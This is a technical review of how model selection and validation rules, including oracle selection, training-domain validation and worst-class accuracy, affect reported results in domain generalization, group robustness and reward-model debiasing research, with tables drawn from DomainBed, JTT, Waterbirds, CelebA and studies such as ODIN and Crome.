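### Colored MNIST, step by step

Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits, each with one of two colours and one of two labels. The digit's shape gives the right label about 75% of the time in all three domains. Colour is the bias, and a single rule for predicting the label from colour is right 90% of the time in the first domain, 80% in the second and only 10% in the third.

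Suppose the third domain is hidden. On held-out training data, a model that follows colour scores about 85% and a model that follows shape scores about 75%. In the test, the colour model scores 10% and the shape model 75%. Training-domain validation would therefore select the colour model, which scores 65 points lower in the test.

If one of the first two domains is hidden instead, the training data include the reversed domain. Colour is then right only about half the time overall, so even standard training learns to use shape. The results by hidden domain follow this pattern closely:

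| Hidden domain | Standard training, no oracle | Standard training, oracle | IRM, no oracle | IRM, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 72.7% | 72.3% | 72.0% | 72.7% |
| Second | 73.2% | 73.1% | 73.2% | 72.8% |
| Reversed | 10.0% | 30.0% | 10.1% | 65.2% |
| Average | 52.0% | 58.5% | 51.8% | 70.2% |

"No oracle" here means training-domain validation. Under that rule, all nine methods scored between 10.0% and 10.5% on the reversed domain.

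IRM can do better because colour is more reliable in one training domain than in the other, while shape is equally reliable in both. A strong enough penalty should therefore make the model rely less on colour and more on shape. The DomainBed search drew the penalty's weight from between 0.1 and 100,000, so the penalty was probably strong enough in some of the 20 settings. But any setting that makes the model use shape lowers its validation accuracy, so the settings at which IRM works are not selected under training-domain validation.

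I would not call IRM's oracle result an illusion.

The method can find the shape rule, and standard training with the same selection data reached only 30.0% accuracy. But the right penalty was chosen only because the selection data showed that colour reverses. Choosing one of 20 settings conveys at most 4.3 bits of information, which was enough here to raise accuracy by 55 points.

The rule also decides which method seems better. The table shows IRM's lead over standard training, in points:

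| | Colored MNIST | All seven datasets | The other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither uses the oracle | −0.2 | −1.0 | −1.1 |
| Both use the oracle | +11.7 | +0.3 | −1.8 |
| Only IRM uses the oracle | +18.2 | +2.2 | −0.6 |

IRM's 18.2-point lead on Colored MNIST shrinks to 11.7 points when both methods use the oracle, because the oracle improves standard training by 6.5 points. Without this artificial dataset, one of seven in the comparison, IRM's small average lead under oracle selection becomes a deficit of 1.8 points.

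Changing the selection rule matters less on ordinary datasets because settings that do well on the training domains tend to do well on the test domain too. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, trained image classifiers with 64 settings and compared their ranking on pooled training-domain validation with their ranking on the test domain. The average rank correlation was 0.81 on VLCS, which combines four photo collections, and 0.94 on Office-Home, which has pictures of everyday objects in four styles, so a different rule mostly replaces one good setting with another. On the reversed domain of Colored MNIST, the two rankings favour opposite answers to the most important choice, whether to rely on colour or shape. Challenge sets for debiasing probably resemble that domain more than VLCS.

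### Does selection explain the earlier gains?

In DomainBed, standard training beat the best published results on four datasets, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that their baseline was strong because of a larger network, heavy data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes), careful tuning and, on one dataset, more training data. The older methods' gains came only partly from tuning on the test domain, and nobody has measured how much.

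In the version of the paper published a year later, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) measured two of these. Replacing an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one raised average accuracy by 3.7 points, and augmentation added 0.5. The larger network raised accuracy more than oracle selection did. By then, the baseline's lead over the best published results had also narrowed, with an average of 81.9% against 81.6%, and a newer method beat the baseline on PACS, 87.8% to 85.5%.

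Training-domain validation may also favour standard training. Many specialised methods become standard training, or something close to it, when their penalty is set to zero. Selecting for accuracy on the training domains will often favour a weak penalty, which makes a tie with standard training likely however well the method would do with a stronger one. Oracle selection does not have this bias, and under it the best method still led standard training by only 0.5 points on average, though an average can hide a large difference, as Colored MNIST shows.

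Oracle selection allows only 20 queries and no early stopping, so it can miss better models and its scores are not an upper limit. On Office-Home, standard training scored slightly lower with the oracle (67.1%) than without it (67.5%), though the difference is within the error bars.

*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) removes the limit on checkpoints. For each training run, it compares the checkpoint that has the best validation accuracy on the training domains (ordinary selection) to the one that scores best on the test domain (the oracle). In one group of models, ordinary selection achieved only about 53% of the oracle's gain in one setting and 26% in another. One model trailed standard training by 1.03 points with ordinary selection but led by 2.80 with the oracle. Some of the oracle's extra gain may come from selecting on noise.

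Recent papers still differ in how they select models. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) follows DomainBed and uses training-domain validation. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising activities from sensor data, mainly uses the same rule but also reports oracle results, warning that they leak information. *Moment Alignment* (2025) reports oracle results in the main text and training-domain results in an appendix. It argues that oracle selection is more realistic because practitioners would rarely deploy a model without checking it on at least a little target-domain data.

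That is a reasonable argument for a team that has such data, but the results then apply only to that target.

### Should validation leave out whole domains?

In DomainBed, standard training averaged 67.0% accuracy with training-domain validation and 63.8% with leave-one-domain-out validation. This seems odd, because leaving out a domain imitates the real test. Most of the gap comes from Colored MNIST, where accuracy fell from 52.0% to 34.2%. On the other six datasets, the average difference was 0.8 points.

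With one domain held out, Colored MNIST has only two training domains, so each validation model trains on just one. If colour relates to the label differently in the two domains, a model that learns to use colour in one fails in the other. The selection rule then probably favours settings that learn very little, since the chosen models scored about 46% on the first two domains, close to chance.

Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, argue that leaving out domains is nevertheless the better rule. They start from a bound on a model's expected error $L$ on a new domain. With $n$ training domains, $m$ examples in each and training error $\hat L$, the following holds with probability at least $1-2\delta$:

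$$L \le \hat L + 2\mathcal{R}_{mn} + 2\mathcal{R}_{n} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2mn}} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The $\mathcal{R}$ terms measure complexity, roughly how well models of this kind could fit random labels. Two of the terms depend on the number of domains but not on the number of examples per domain, so collecting more images from the same sources doesn't reduce them. Li and colleagues conclude that a model meant for new domains should be simpler than one meant for familiar domains, and that validating on familiar domains will lead to choosing models that are too complex.

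The bound supports the direction of this argument but is little help in estimating the size of the effect. With three training domains and $\delta = 0.05$, its last term alone is 2.35, while the error cannot exceed 1.

Their experiments are more persuasive. They trained linear classifiers on features from a fixed, pretrained network, which left a single regularisation strength to tune and removed most of the randomness of neural network training. Here are their results beside DomainBed's results for standard training:

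| | Linear, familiar domains | Linear, left-out domains | DomainBed, familiar domains | DomainBed, left-out domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 70.6% | 74.3% | 85.7% | 83.3% |
| TerraIncognita | 38.8% | 45.4% | 47.2% | 46.2% |
| Office-Home | 73.1% | 73.6% | 67.5% | 67.3% |
| VLCS | 80.5% | 80.4% | 77.4% | 76.8% |

The two studies disagree mainly on PACS and TerraIncognita. Li and colleagues blame DomainBed's search, arguing that 20 settings and three repetitions are far too few to tune a deep network reliably. But Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reported in 2021 that running more than 20 trials did not significantly improve their results. This doesn't settle the matter, because extra trials may not help much if each validation score is noisy.

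Zaveri's November 2026 study is the most careful test so far because it separates two ways in which test results can leak. Even if a rule uses no test data to choose a setting, test results can still influence it if its designer looked at results on the same benchmarks while developing it. Zaveri therefore developed a rule on VLCS and Office-Home, with full access to their test results, and froze it before training anything on two other datasets.

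Of 64 settings, the rule keeps the 16 with the best pooled validation accuracy. It then scores each by its average accuracy on left-out training domains minus the standard deviation across those domains, which rewards consistency. On the 14 test domains of TerraIncognita and SVIRO (images of car interiors), the frozen rule beat pooled validation by 0.097 points, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960. It did better on five domains and worse on nine.

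In all 14 cases, the rule found a setting with a better robustness score on the training domains, so the search worked. But the better score did not reliably lead to better test accuracy. Retraining noise was also large, and in 11 of the 14 cases, which setting did better depended on the seed.

Zaveri then chose among ten selection rules by their performance on three datasets and scored the chosen rule on the fourth. On average, the chosen rules did 0.425 points worse than plain pooled validation. The analysis was retrospective and used only four datasets, but it suggests that selection rules can themselves overfit to benchmarks.

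These findings do not refute Li and colleagues' result for linear models. Zaveri's rule was limited to settings that already scored well in pooled validation, and the networks trained for only 200 steps. Leaving out domains also means that each validation model trains on one domain fewer than the final model, and the harm from this may vary between kinds of model. The evidence supports trying the rule when the main choice is how simple a linear model should be, but not assuming that it will help neural networks.

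Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, prove that no rule using only training-domain data can always pick the most accurate checkpoint if the test domain could be anything. When two checkpoints label an input differently, the test domain could consist only of that input, and either checkpoint's label could be the correct one. The training data would be the same in both cases, so they give a rule no basis for choosing between the checkpoints.

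Selecting a model without test data therefore always requires an assumption about the shift. Holding out a bias family when selecting a reward model would assume that the held-out family resembles the biases that appear later.

Selection rules can still be useful when shifts have some structure. Liu and colleagues keep the checkpoints within half a point of the best validation accuracy and choose the one whose predicted probabilities are most reliable on the training domains. They set the half-point margin using PACS and then ran the rule on Office-Home and TerraIncognita, where the predicted probabilities improved and accuracy changed by +0.21 points, with an interval from −0.06 to +0.50. They disclose that they saw those results before fixing how the rule combines two measures of reliability.

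The accuracy margin was essential. Without it, the rule selected for calibration alone, and on Office-Home it picked the untrained starting checkpoint in about 95% of runs, with a test accuracy of around 2%.

### Leakage through pretraining and search ranges

Information about the test domains can still leak under a standard selection rule. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points to two ways this can happen in DomainBed.

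The range of settings can leak information from the test domain. DomainBed draws 20 settings at random, but researchers choose the range. If they narrow it to values that did well on the test domain in earlier experiments, the search benefits from the oracle even if it follows every rule afterwards. Yu and colleagues lowered the range of penalty weights for MMD tenfold because its training loss would not fall otherwise. They disclosed the change, and their reason required no test data. Without such an explanation, readers could not tell a harmless change from a leak.

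They propose testing each trained model on several domains at once, since it is harder to find one setting that happens to suit them all. To check this, they measured how much better oracle selection did than training-domain validation when choosing one setting for a single test domain or for three together. NICO++ sorts photographs by their surroundings, and DomainNet sorts images by style.

| Test domains | Oracle gain, one domain | Oracle gain, three domains |
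|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quickdraw, real, sketch | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clipart, infograph, painting | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim | 0.49 | 0.10 |

The gain fell by between 35% and 79%. Yu and colleagues also regard choosing a model by worst-group accuracy as oracle selection, at least for methods presented as not needing group labels.

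Yu and colleagues are also concerned about pretraining, because most methods start from a network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and some test domains consist of similar photographs. They compared fine-tuning the whole network on the training domains with updating only its last layer, which relies more heavily on what the network learned from ImageNet. On Office-Home, updating only the last layer did better (67.9% against 65.5%). On PACS, it did about as well as fine-tuning the whole network when tested on photos (97.7% against 97.4%) but far worse on sketches (45.9% against 77.1%). When the network was pretrained without category labels, fine-tuning the whole network did better on Office-Home (57.3% against 43.4%).

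Yu and colleagues interpret this as leakage from ImageNet's labels, but acknowledge that fine-tuning may instead damage features that were already good. Either way, a high score on a photo domain may be weak evidence of what a method learned from its training domains. This kind of leakage is closer to contamination than to model selection leakage, but it can also change which method looks best.

Several rankings changed when ten methods were rerun with label-free pretraining and, where the datasets allowed, two test domains at a time. Fishr fell from third to eighth with one network and to sixth with another, while RSC rose from seventh to second with both. SWAD, which averages a model's weights over part of its training run, came first every time and beat standard training by 3.3 and 2.0 points. DomainBed's original finding therefore applies to the methods it tested in 2020, but not to every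 later method.

Pretraining has since grown from about a million labelled photographs to hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed images in the tests' styles from web data, then trained CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on the rest. They found that examples in those styles explained a significant portion of CLIP's usual performance.

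Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, looked at how well pretraining had taught each test image, not just whether it had included similar ones. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how closely a CLIP-style model matched each image in five DomainBed datasets with the text of its correct label. They then scored methods separately on well-matched and poorly matched images:

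| | Well matched | Poorly matched |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CLIPood, the best single method | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Training that includes the test domain | 91.0% | 75.8% |

CLIPood scores 27.6 points lower on poorly matched images than on well-matched ones. Pretraining doesn't account for the whole drop, because poorly matched images are harder even for a model trained on the test domain, but that model loses only 15.2 points. CLIPood still beats standard training by 10 points on the poorly matched images, which suggests that its advantage doesn't come only from pretraining overlap.

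Teterwak and colleagues used the hyperparameters that each method's creators recommended. If any of those creators had consulted DomainBed's test domains when choosing them, splitting the test images afterwards would not remove that information from the scores.

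## Do methods for unlabelled groups work without a labelled validation set?

Just Train Twice (JTT), the best-known of these methods, does not work without a labelled validation set. Its worst-group accuracy on the standard benchmark falls from 86.7% to 62.5% when its developers choose its settings by average accuracy instead of with group labels. Some methods from 2025 and 2026 lose only a few points without the labels, although their developers also knew which biases the benchmarks contain.

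Researchers who study group robustness sort examples into groups by their label and the value of a bias, then try to raise accuracy on the group where it is lowest. Methods for unlabelled groups don't need group labels in the training data, but most still need them in the validation data.

### Waterbirds

The usual benchmark is Waterbirds, which consists of photographs of birds cut out and pasted onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so the background is a bias. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) give the accuracy of standard training on each group:

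| Group | Share of training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 73% | 99.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22% | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 4% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1% | 72.6% |

Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Average accuracy is 97.3%, which hides the weakness on the two rare groups.

In the validation and test sets, half the birds of each kind appear on each background. The validation set therefore lacks the bias, so a team can learn something about the bias from it without looking at any group labels.

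In a second benchmark, CelebA, the task is to predict whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair. The bias is gender, and blond men are the rarest group, with 1,387 of 162,770 training images.

### How JTT works

JTT has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary model on the training data for $T$ epochs.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong. Call this the error set, $E$.
3. Train a second model on the same data, with each example in $E$ repeated $\lambda$ times.

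The second model minimises

$$\lambda \sum_{(x,y)\in E} \ell(x,y) + \sum_{(x,y)\notin E} \ell(x,y)$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary loss on one example. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives standard training.

The first model should learn the background before it learns much about birds, so many of its mistakes should be birds on the unusual background. Finding those mistakes requires only class labels. On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. Waterbirds on land made up 19.1% of the error set, compared with 1.2% of the training data. These figures imply that the error set has about 260 images, which at $\lambda = 100$ make up roughly 85% of the second model's training examples in each epoch.

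About half of the examples in the error set were waterbirds on water, where the background predicts the correct label. Liu and colleagues suspect that these were included because waterbirds are the rarer class. Removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so part of JTT's benefit seems to come from correcting class imbalance.

The method depends on stopping the first model at the right time. If it trains for too long, it may fit every training example and leave the error set empty. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high for $T$ between 40 and 60 epochs and lower outside that range. Checking directly whether an error set contains the right examples requires knowing the groups. Liu and colleagues therefore chose $T$ and $\lambda$ by worst-group accuracy on the labelled validation set, along with the learning rate, the regularisation strength and the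 final checkpoint. This gave $T = 60$ and $\lambda = 100$ on Waterbirds, and $T = 1$ and $\lambda = 50$ on CelebA.

### What happens without the labels

Liu and colleagues then tuned JTT and two similar methods by average validation accuracy instead. CVaR DRO concentrates on whichever training examples currently have the highest loss. LfF trains a deliberately biased model alongside the main one and gives more weight to examples that the biased model finds hard. The table shows worst-group test accuracy:

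| | Waterbirds, tuned on average | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | | 72.6% | | 47.2% |
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| LfF | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

JTT lost 24 points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA, more than the 14 and 34 points it had gained over standard training. All three methods did worse when tuned on average accuracy than standard training did when tuned on worst-group accuracy. That comparison is unfair to them, but the ablation has no figure for standard training tuned on average accuracy.

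The fall on Waterbirds is surprisingly large, given that the validation set had already removed the bias. The way the average was calculated may explain it. The group accuracies for standard training average to 97.3% only if each group is weighted by its share of the training data. If each group is weighted by its share of the test images, the average is about 86%. If Liu and colleagues also weighted validation accuracy by share of the training data, tuning on the average reintroduced the bias.

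Selecting models with group labels is still common. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) chooses hyperparameters and stopping points by worst-group validation accuracy. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes tuning by hand on worst-group and average accuracy, but only on one version of each of two benchmarks. It then uses the same settings for the other versions, including a Waterbirds training set with no minority examples. This is a harder test than usual, although the bias is still the background.

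### Worst-class accuracy as a substitute

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, ran the largest study of this question. They compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training over 10,000 models. For each algorithm, they tried 16 randomly chosen settings and reran the best one with three seeds. They ran the comparison with group labels in both training and validation data, in validation data only, and in neither.

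When the validation set had no group labels, models were selected by worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on whichever class the model handles worst, which requires only the ordinary labels. Removing the group labels from validation then lowered worst-group accuracy by less than 2 points on average, whereas earlier work that selected models by average accuracy had found drops of over 20 points.

Honda and colleagues cite the same study for a more pessimistic conclusion, that these methods do badly on out-of-distribution data unless they are tuned on it. The results also support this. Without any group labels, JTT averaged 60.1% over the 12 datasets and standard training averaged 59.9%. JTT was 2 points ahead on Waterbirds and 9 points behind on CelebA. Its small average gain resembles its result on HANS, where it barely beat standard training once Honda and colleagues selected checkpoints on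 in-distribution data.

Missing labels can't be the only reason for JTT's poor accuracy in this benchmark. Even with oracle selection on the test set, it reached 72.0% on Waterbirds, far below the original 86.7%. Yang and colleagues searched learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.01, while Liu and colleagues got the original result with 0.00001 and very strong regularisation. Those settings were outside the search range, so no selection rule could have found them.

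### When the substitute works

Worst-class accuracy is useful when the bias hurts one class more than another. Yang and colleagues tested this by using different rules to decide when to stop training, then comparing each with an oracle that picks the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy on the test set. CheXpert contains chest X-rays, and MetaShift contains photographs of cats and dogs. The second column gives the difference between the shares of the largest and smallest classes, and the last two give the worst-group accuracy lost relative to the oracle, in points:

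| | Class imbalance | Lost with worst-class accuracy | Lost with overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 54 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| CelebA | 70 | 5.0 | 18.6 |
| CheXpert | 80 | 0.4 | 30.9 |
| MetaShift | 13 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| MNLI | 0 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Average of all 12 datasets | | 2.4 | 10.2 |

The advantage of worst-class accuracy over overall accuracy depends heavily on class imbalance. It averaged 13.7 points in the six datasets where the imbalance is above 50 points, and 1.9 points in the other six, where the imbalance is 20 points or less. The exception is a dataset that combines X-rays from two hospitals. It is the most imbalanced of all, but the advantage there was only 1.3 points.

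Even with imbalanced classes, the worst group affects the rule only through the overall score of the class that contains it. Blond men make up about 6% of the blond people in CelebA's training data. If the validation data have a similar mix, a model that gained 30 points on blond men and lost 2 on blond women would score slightly lower on the blond class, and the rule would reject it. The rule probably works as well as it does because models that predict "blond" more readily tend to improve on both groups.

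How well simple class balancing works also depends on the dataset. In CivilComments, the task is to predict whether an online comment is toxic, and the groups depend on which demographic identities the comment mentions. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, point out that toxic comments are scarce for every identity, so balancing the classes corrects most of the group imbalance. In Waterbirds and CelebA, the rare group is a small part of its class, and balancing the classes doesn't change its share of that class.

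If the bias hurts both classes equally, a model is equally accurate on each, so its worst-class accuracy equals its average accuracy. Selecting models by worst-class accuracy is then subject to the validation dilemma and can favour the biased model.

### Why it doesn't carry over to preference pairs

Preference data are always in that position. One could treat "the first response is better" and "the second response is better" as two classes, but the order of the responses is arbitrary. A reward model scores each response separately, so the order doesn't affect whether it ranks a pair correctly. If a team lists every pair in both orders, accuracy is the same on both classes and equals overall accuracy. If it shuffles the order, the two accuracies differ only by chance.

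For a length bias, the useful groups are pairs where the longer response is better and pairs where the shorter one is better, but someone has to suspect the bias to divide the data this way. A team could instead look at the worst accuracy across types of prompt, such as maths and casual chat. That would help only if the bias did more harm in some types than in others, and I know of no reason to expect this of an unknown bias.

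### Is a small labelled set good enough?

One reply is that labelling a validation set takes little work, even when labelling the training data takes too much. Liu and colleagues tested how small the validation set could be. On Waterbirds, JTT scored 86.9% with a tenth of the validation data (119 images), about the same as with all of it, but only 76.0% with a twentieth. On CelebA, a twentieth (993 images) was enough.

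Labels are most valuable when the training data contain few minority examples. *ProME* (2026) reports an experiment that refits a model's final layer on group-balanced data from either the training set or the validation set. Using validation data instead of training data raised worst-group accuracy by 18.7 points on Waterbirds, where the smallest training group has 56 images, but by only 1.8 points on CelebA. The labels were used for training as well as selection, so these gains do not measure the effect of selection alone.

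Small validation sets make model selection noisy. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that searching fewer settings made the chosen model less likely to have fit the few minority validation examples by chance. On one image dataset, the link between validation and test scores was fragile even with correct bias labels, although the model with the best validation score also generalised best.

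For a known bias, a small labelled set is often the sensible choice. A team worried about length can count words and find a few hundred pairs where the shorter response is better. But it can't label a bias it hasn't thought of. Liu and colleagues concede that JTT's users have to know about the spurious correlations and define the groups accordingly. JTT's 86.7% is therefore evidence about a known bias, even though its training step uses no group labels.

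### Selecting without any group labels

Several newer methods replace the group labels with information from a model. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) uses the predictions of a network pretrained without labels as a stand-in for the bias when choosing hyperparameters and deciding when to stop training. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) proposes dividing part of the validation set into inferred groups and choosing the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy.

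Inferred groups don't have to follow the classes, so this approach could be tried on preference pairs. But the inferred groups may reflect some other feature. In the reproducibility study, the team also selected models using bias labels from SpRAy, a tool that looks for shortcuts by clustering explanations of a model's predictions. On the same fragile dataset, this was about as arbitrary as picking a model at random, possibly because SpRAy had found a different bias.

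Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, look inside the model instead. For each neuron in the last hidden layer and each class, they take the median activation on examples the model gets wrong and subtract the median on those it gets right:

$$\delta_i^y = \text{median}_{\text{wrong}} - \text{median}_{\text{right}}$$

A positive value suggests that the neuron contributes to mistakes. They switch these neurons off, retrain the final layer, and repeat. They then choose the model with the highest sum of the absolute values of $\delta_i^y$ over all neurons and classes.

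Jo and colleagues reweight the training data to resemble a reference set, which normally consists of validation images chosen by group. They also tested a version without group labels, using the whole validation set as the reference and selecting models by average accuracy. The table compares worst-group accuracy with and without group labels. BAM, which Zheng and colleagues include for comparison, gives more weight to examples that a deliberately biased model gets wrong.

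| | Waterbirds, no group labels | Waterbirds, labelled validation | CelebA, no group labels | CelebA, labelled validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT (Liu and colleagues) | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |
| BAM (Zheng and colleagues) | 89.1% | 89.2% | 80.1% | 83.5% |
| NeuronTune (Zheng and colleagues) | 92.2% | | 83.1% | |
| Optimal transport reweighting (Jo and colleagues) | 89.3% | 90.9% | | 90.4% |

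BAM and NeuronTune did much better than JTT without group labels. BAM lost only 0.1 points on Waterbirds and 3.4 on CelebA when tuned without them, and NeuronTune beat JTT tuned with them on both datasets.

The Waterbirds figures need careful interpretation because the dataset's validation set is balanced. Jo and colleagues say that their 89.3% result probably benefits from this balance, and they expect the approach to work when the validation data are representative of the test data. There is usually no reason to assume such representativeness when the bias is unknown.

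NeuronTune also relies on the validation set, which it uses to find the biased neurons. When Zheng and colleagues used training data for this step, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.2% to 78.0% on Waterbirds and from 83.1% to 58.5% on CelebA. They attribute this to the model memorising its training data. That seems likely, because the fall was larger on CelebA, whose validation set is an ordinary split without Waterbirds' artificial balance.

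Group labels may still have influenced the development of these methods. Zheng and colleagues say they found empirically that a high total selects a robust model, which requires comparing totals with worst-group accuracy on data with known groups. If those data were Waterbirds and CelebA, the rule may be overfitted to those benchmarks, much as selection rules were overfitted to datasets in Zaveri's experiments. Yang and colleagues' evidence for worst-class accuracy is also limited, because they considered only one bias per dataset and left selection under several biases to future work.

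Zheng and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on named groups. They trained on ImageNet-9, which contains photographs in nine broad categories, and tested on ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs chosen because standard classifiers mislabel them. NeuronTune scored 37.3%, compared with 24.9% for standard training and 36.0% for the best earlier method in their comparison.

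## How do reward model debiasing studies choose their settings?

Researchers often don't say how they chose their settings. They name the data used to choose the reward model's learning rate in only one of the four debiasing studies compared below. In two of the four, they disclose a choice guided by the same kind of scores they later reported. When researchers don't explain a choice, readers can't rule out leakage, though the omission isn't evidence of it.

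### A typical experiment

Suppose a team wants a reward model that resists biases nobody has named. It trains twice, first the reward model and then a language model, and a test score can guide a choice at every step:

1. **Data.** The team collects preference pairs, adds synthetic ones and filters them. It has to decide which kinds of synthetic pair to use and which language model writes them.
2. **Objective.** It adds a debiasing term to the loss and picks a strength.
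3. **Training.** It tries several learning rates and keeps one checkpoint. Accuracy on held-out preference pairs can guide this choice, and so can a benchmark.
4. **Reward model test.** It runs a bias test or a public benchmark such as *RewardBench* (2024), a collection of prompts with a chosen and a rejected response to each, covering chat, reasoning and safety. If a poor score sends the team back to an earlier step, the benchmark has become a validation set.
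5. **Policy.** It uses the reward model to improve a language model, which researchers call the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and the reward model keeps the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training pushes the policy towards high-scoring responses, while a KL penalty keeps it close to where it started. The team chooses the penalty's strength and when to stop.
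6. **Judging.** People or a strong language model such as GPT-4 compare the policy's responses with a baseline's.

The last two steps allow a second round of selection. If the team picks the policy checkpoint that GPT-4 rates highest and then reports GPT-4's rating of it, the team has used the test to choose the checkpoint, even if it trained the reward model without looking at any benchmark.

### What four studies disclosed

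In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) target only length. Their reward model has two outputs, one trained to correlate with response length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. They discard the length output before reinforcement learning.

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) target any feature that doesn't depend on the prompt, such as bold type or a stock opening phrase. They pair prompts with responses written for other prompts. They label a response written for the prompt as better than a borrowed one, and two borrowed responses as a tie, which spreads such features more evenly between winners and losers.

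*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) also targets unspecified biases. Its method, Crome, uses a language model to list five qualities that a good answer should have, such as accuracy, and to rewrite answers to be better or worse on one of them. Crome also adds neutral pairs, most of which attach two answers to an unrelated question and label them a tie.

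In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) address five named biases: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They fine-tune existing reward models on pairs whose rejected response shows one of these biases.

The table lists what each team says about its choices. LIMA, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval-2 are prompt sets for comparing policies. WildGuardTest covers safety, and GSM8K covers school maths. reWordBench is a reworded version of RewardBench.

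| | Settings tuned or compared | Data used to choose | Data reported | Seeds | Tuning of baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Learning rate; policy settings and checkpoints | Validation accuracy for the learning rate; GPT-4 scores on LIMA for policies | GPT-4 and human verdicts on LIMA; four ability benchmarks | Not stated | Same learning rate search; larger policy search |
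| Liu and colleagues | Reward model settings; policy learning rate | Grid search, data not stated | RewardBench, MT-Bench, AlpacaEval-2, planted biases | Not stated | Same recipe for standard training; no search described for ODIN |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Weight on ties; type of neutral pair | "A validation set" for the weight; not stated for the type | RewardBench, reWordBench, WildGuardTest, GSM8K | Three for one base model, one for two others | Same training settings for all |
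| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Which biases to combine in one model | Results on the test pairs | The same test pairs; RewardBench | Not stated | Baseline is the model before fine-tuning |

The entry for Crome's tie weight omits that the paper gives two different accounts of how it was set. The main text fixes the weight at 1, while an appendix describes tuning it on a validation set. These could both be true if the tuning selected 1.

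### Held-out pairs favour the biased model

The validation dilemma shows up in real reward models. Chen and colleagues report accuracy separately for pairs where the longer response is better and pairs where the shorter one is. The last column is the simple average of the two, which estimates accuracy on a test where length carries no information:

| | Longer preferred | Shorter preferred | Validation | Balanced |
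|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 86.8% | 39.3% | 70.1% | 63.1% |
| Length term only | 83.3% | 44.8% | 70.1% | 64.1% |
| Full ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% | 69.2% | 63.9% |

The longer response wins in 66% of these pairs. Under the rule from the first section, debiasing raises validation accuracy only if the gain on the other pairs is more than 1.9 times the loss on the pairs where the longer response wins. Full ODIN gains 6.1 points and loses 4.4, a ratio of 1.4, so its validation accuracy falls although its balanced accuracy rises.

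Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by using validation accuracy only to choose the learning rate. They left both debiasing weights at 1, which they found worked reasonably well in reinforcement learning "without excessive tuning". They don't say how many other values they tried.

The conflict is sharper for Crome. On held-out pairs from its training source, standard training scored 74.6%, RRM 75.2% and Crome 74.0%. The same models scored 60.0%, 64.7% and 72.7% respectively on reWordBench, and 81.2%, 82.5% and 87.8% on RewardBench. A team that relied on held-out pairs would have picked RRM, which scored eight points below Crome on reWordBench. Teams are therefore strongly tempted to make such choices on the benchmark, and a reader needs to know whether this team did.

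### Choosing among versions of a method

Srivastava and colleagues compared five versions of Crome on RewardBench and reWordBench, the same benchmarks they use for their main results. One version has no neutral pairs. The other four make them from answers attached to unrelated questions, paraphrases, rewrites that match the worse answer's content to the better one's, or a mixture. Unrelated questions did best on RewardBench, and content-matching rewrites did best on reWordBench. They chose unrelated questions for their main method. Their stated reason is that a rewrite meant to change only style may also change substance. This reason doesn't depend on test scores, but they don't say whether the scores also influenced their choice.

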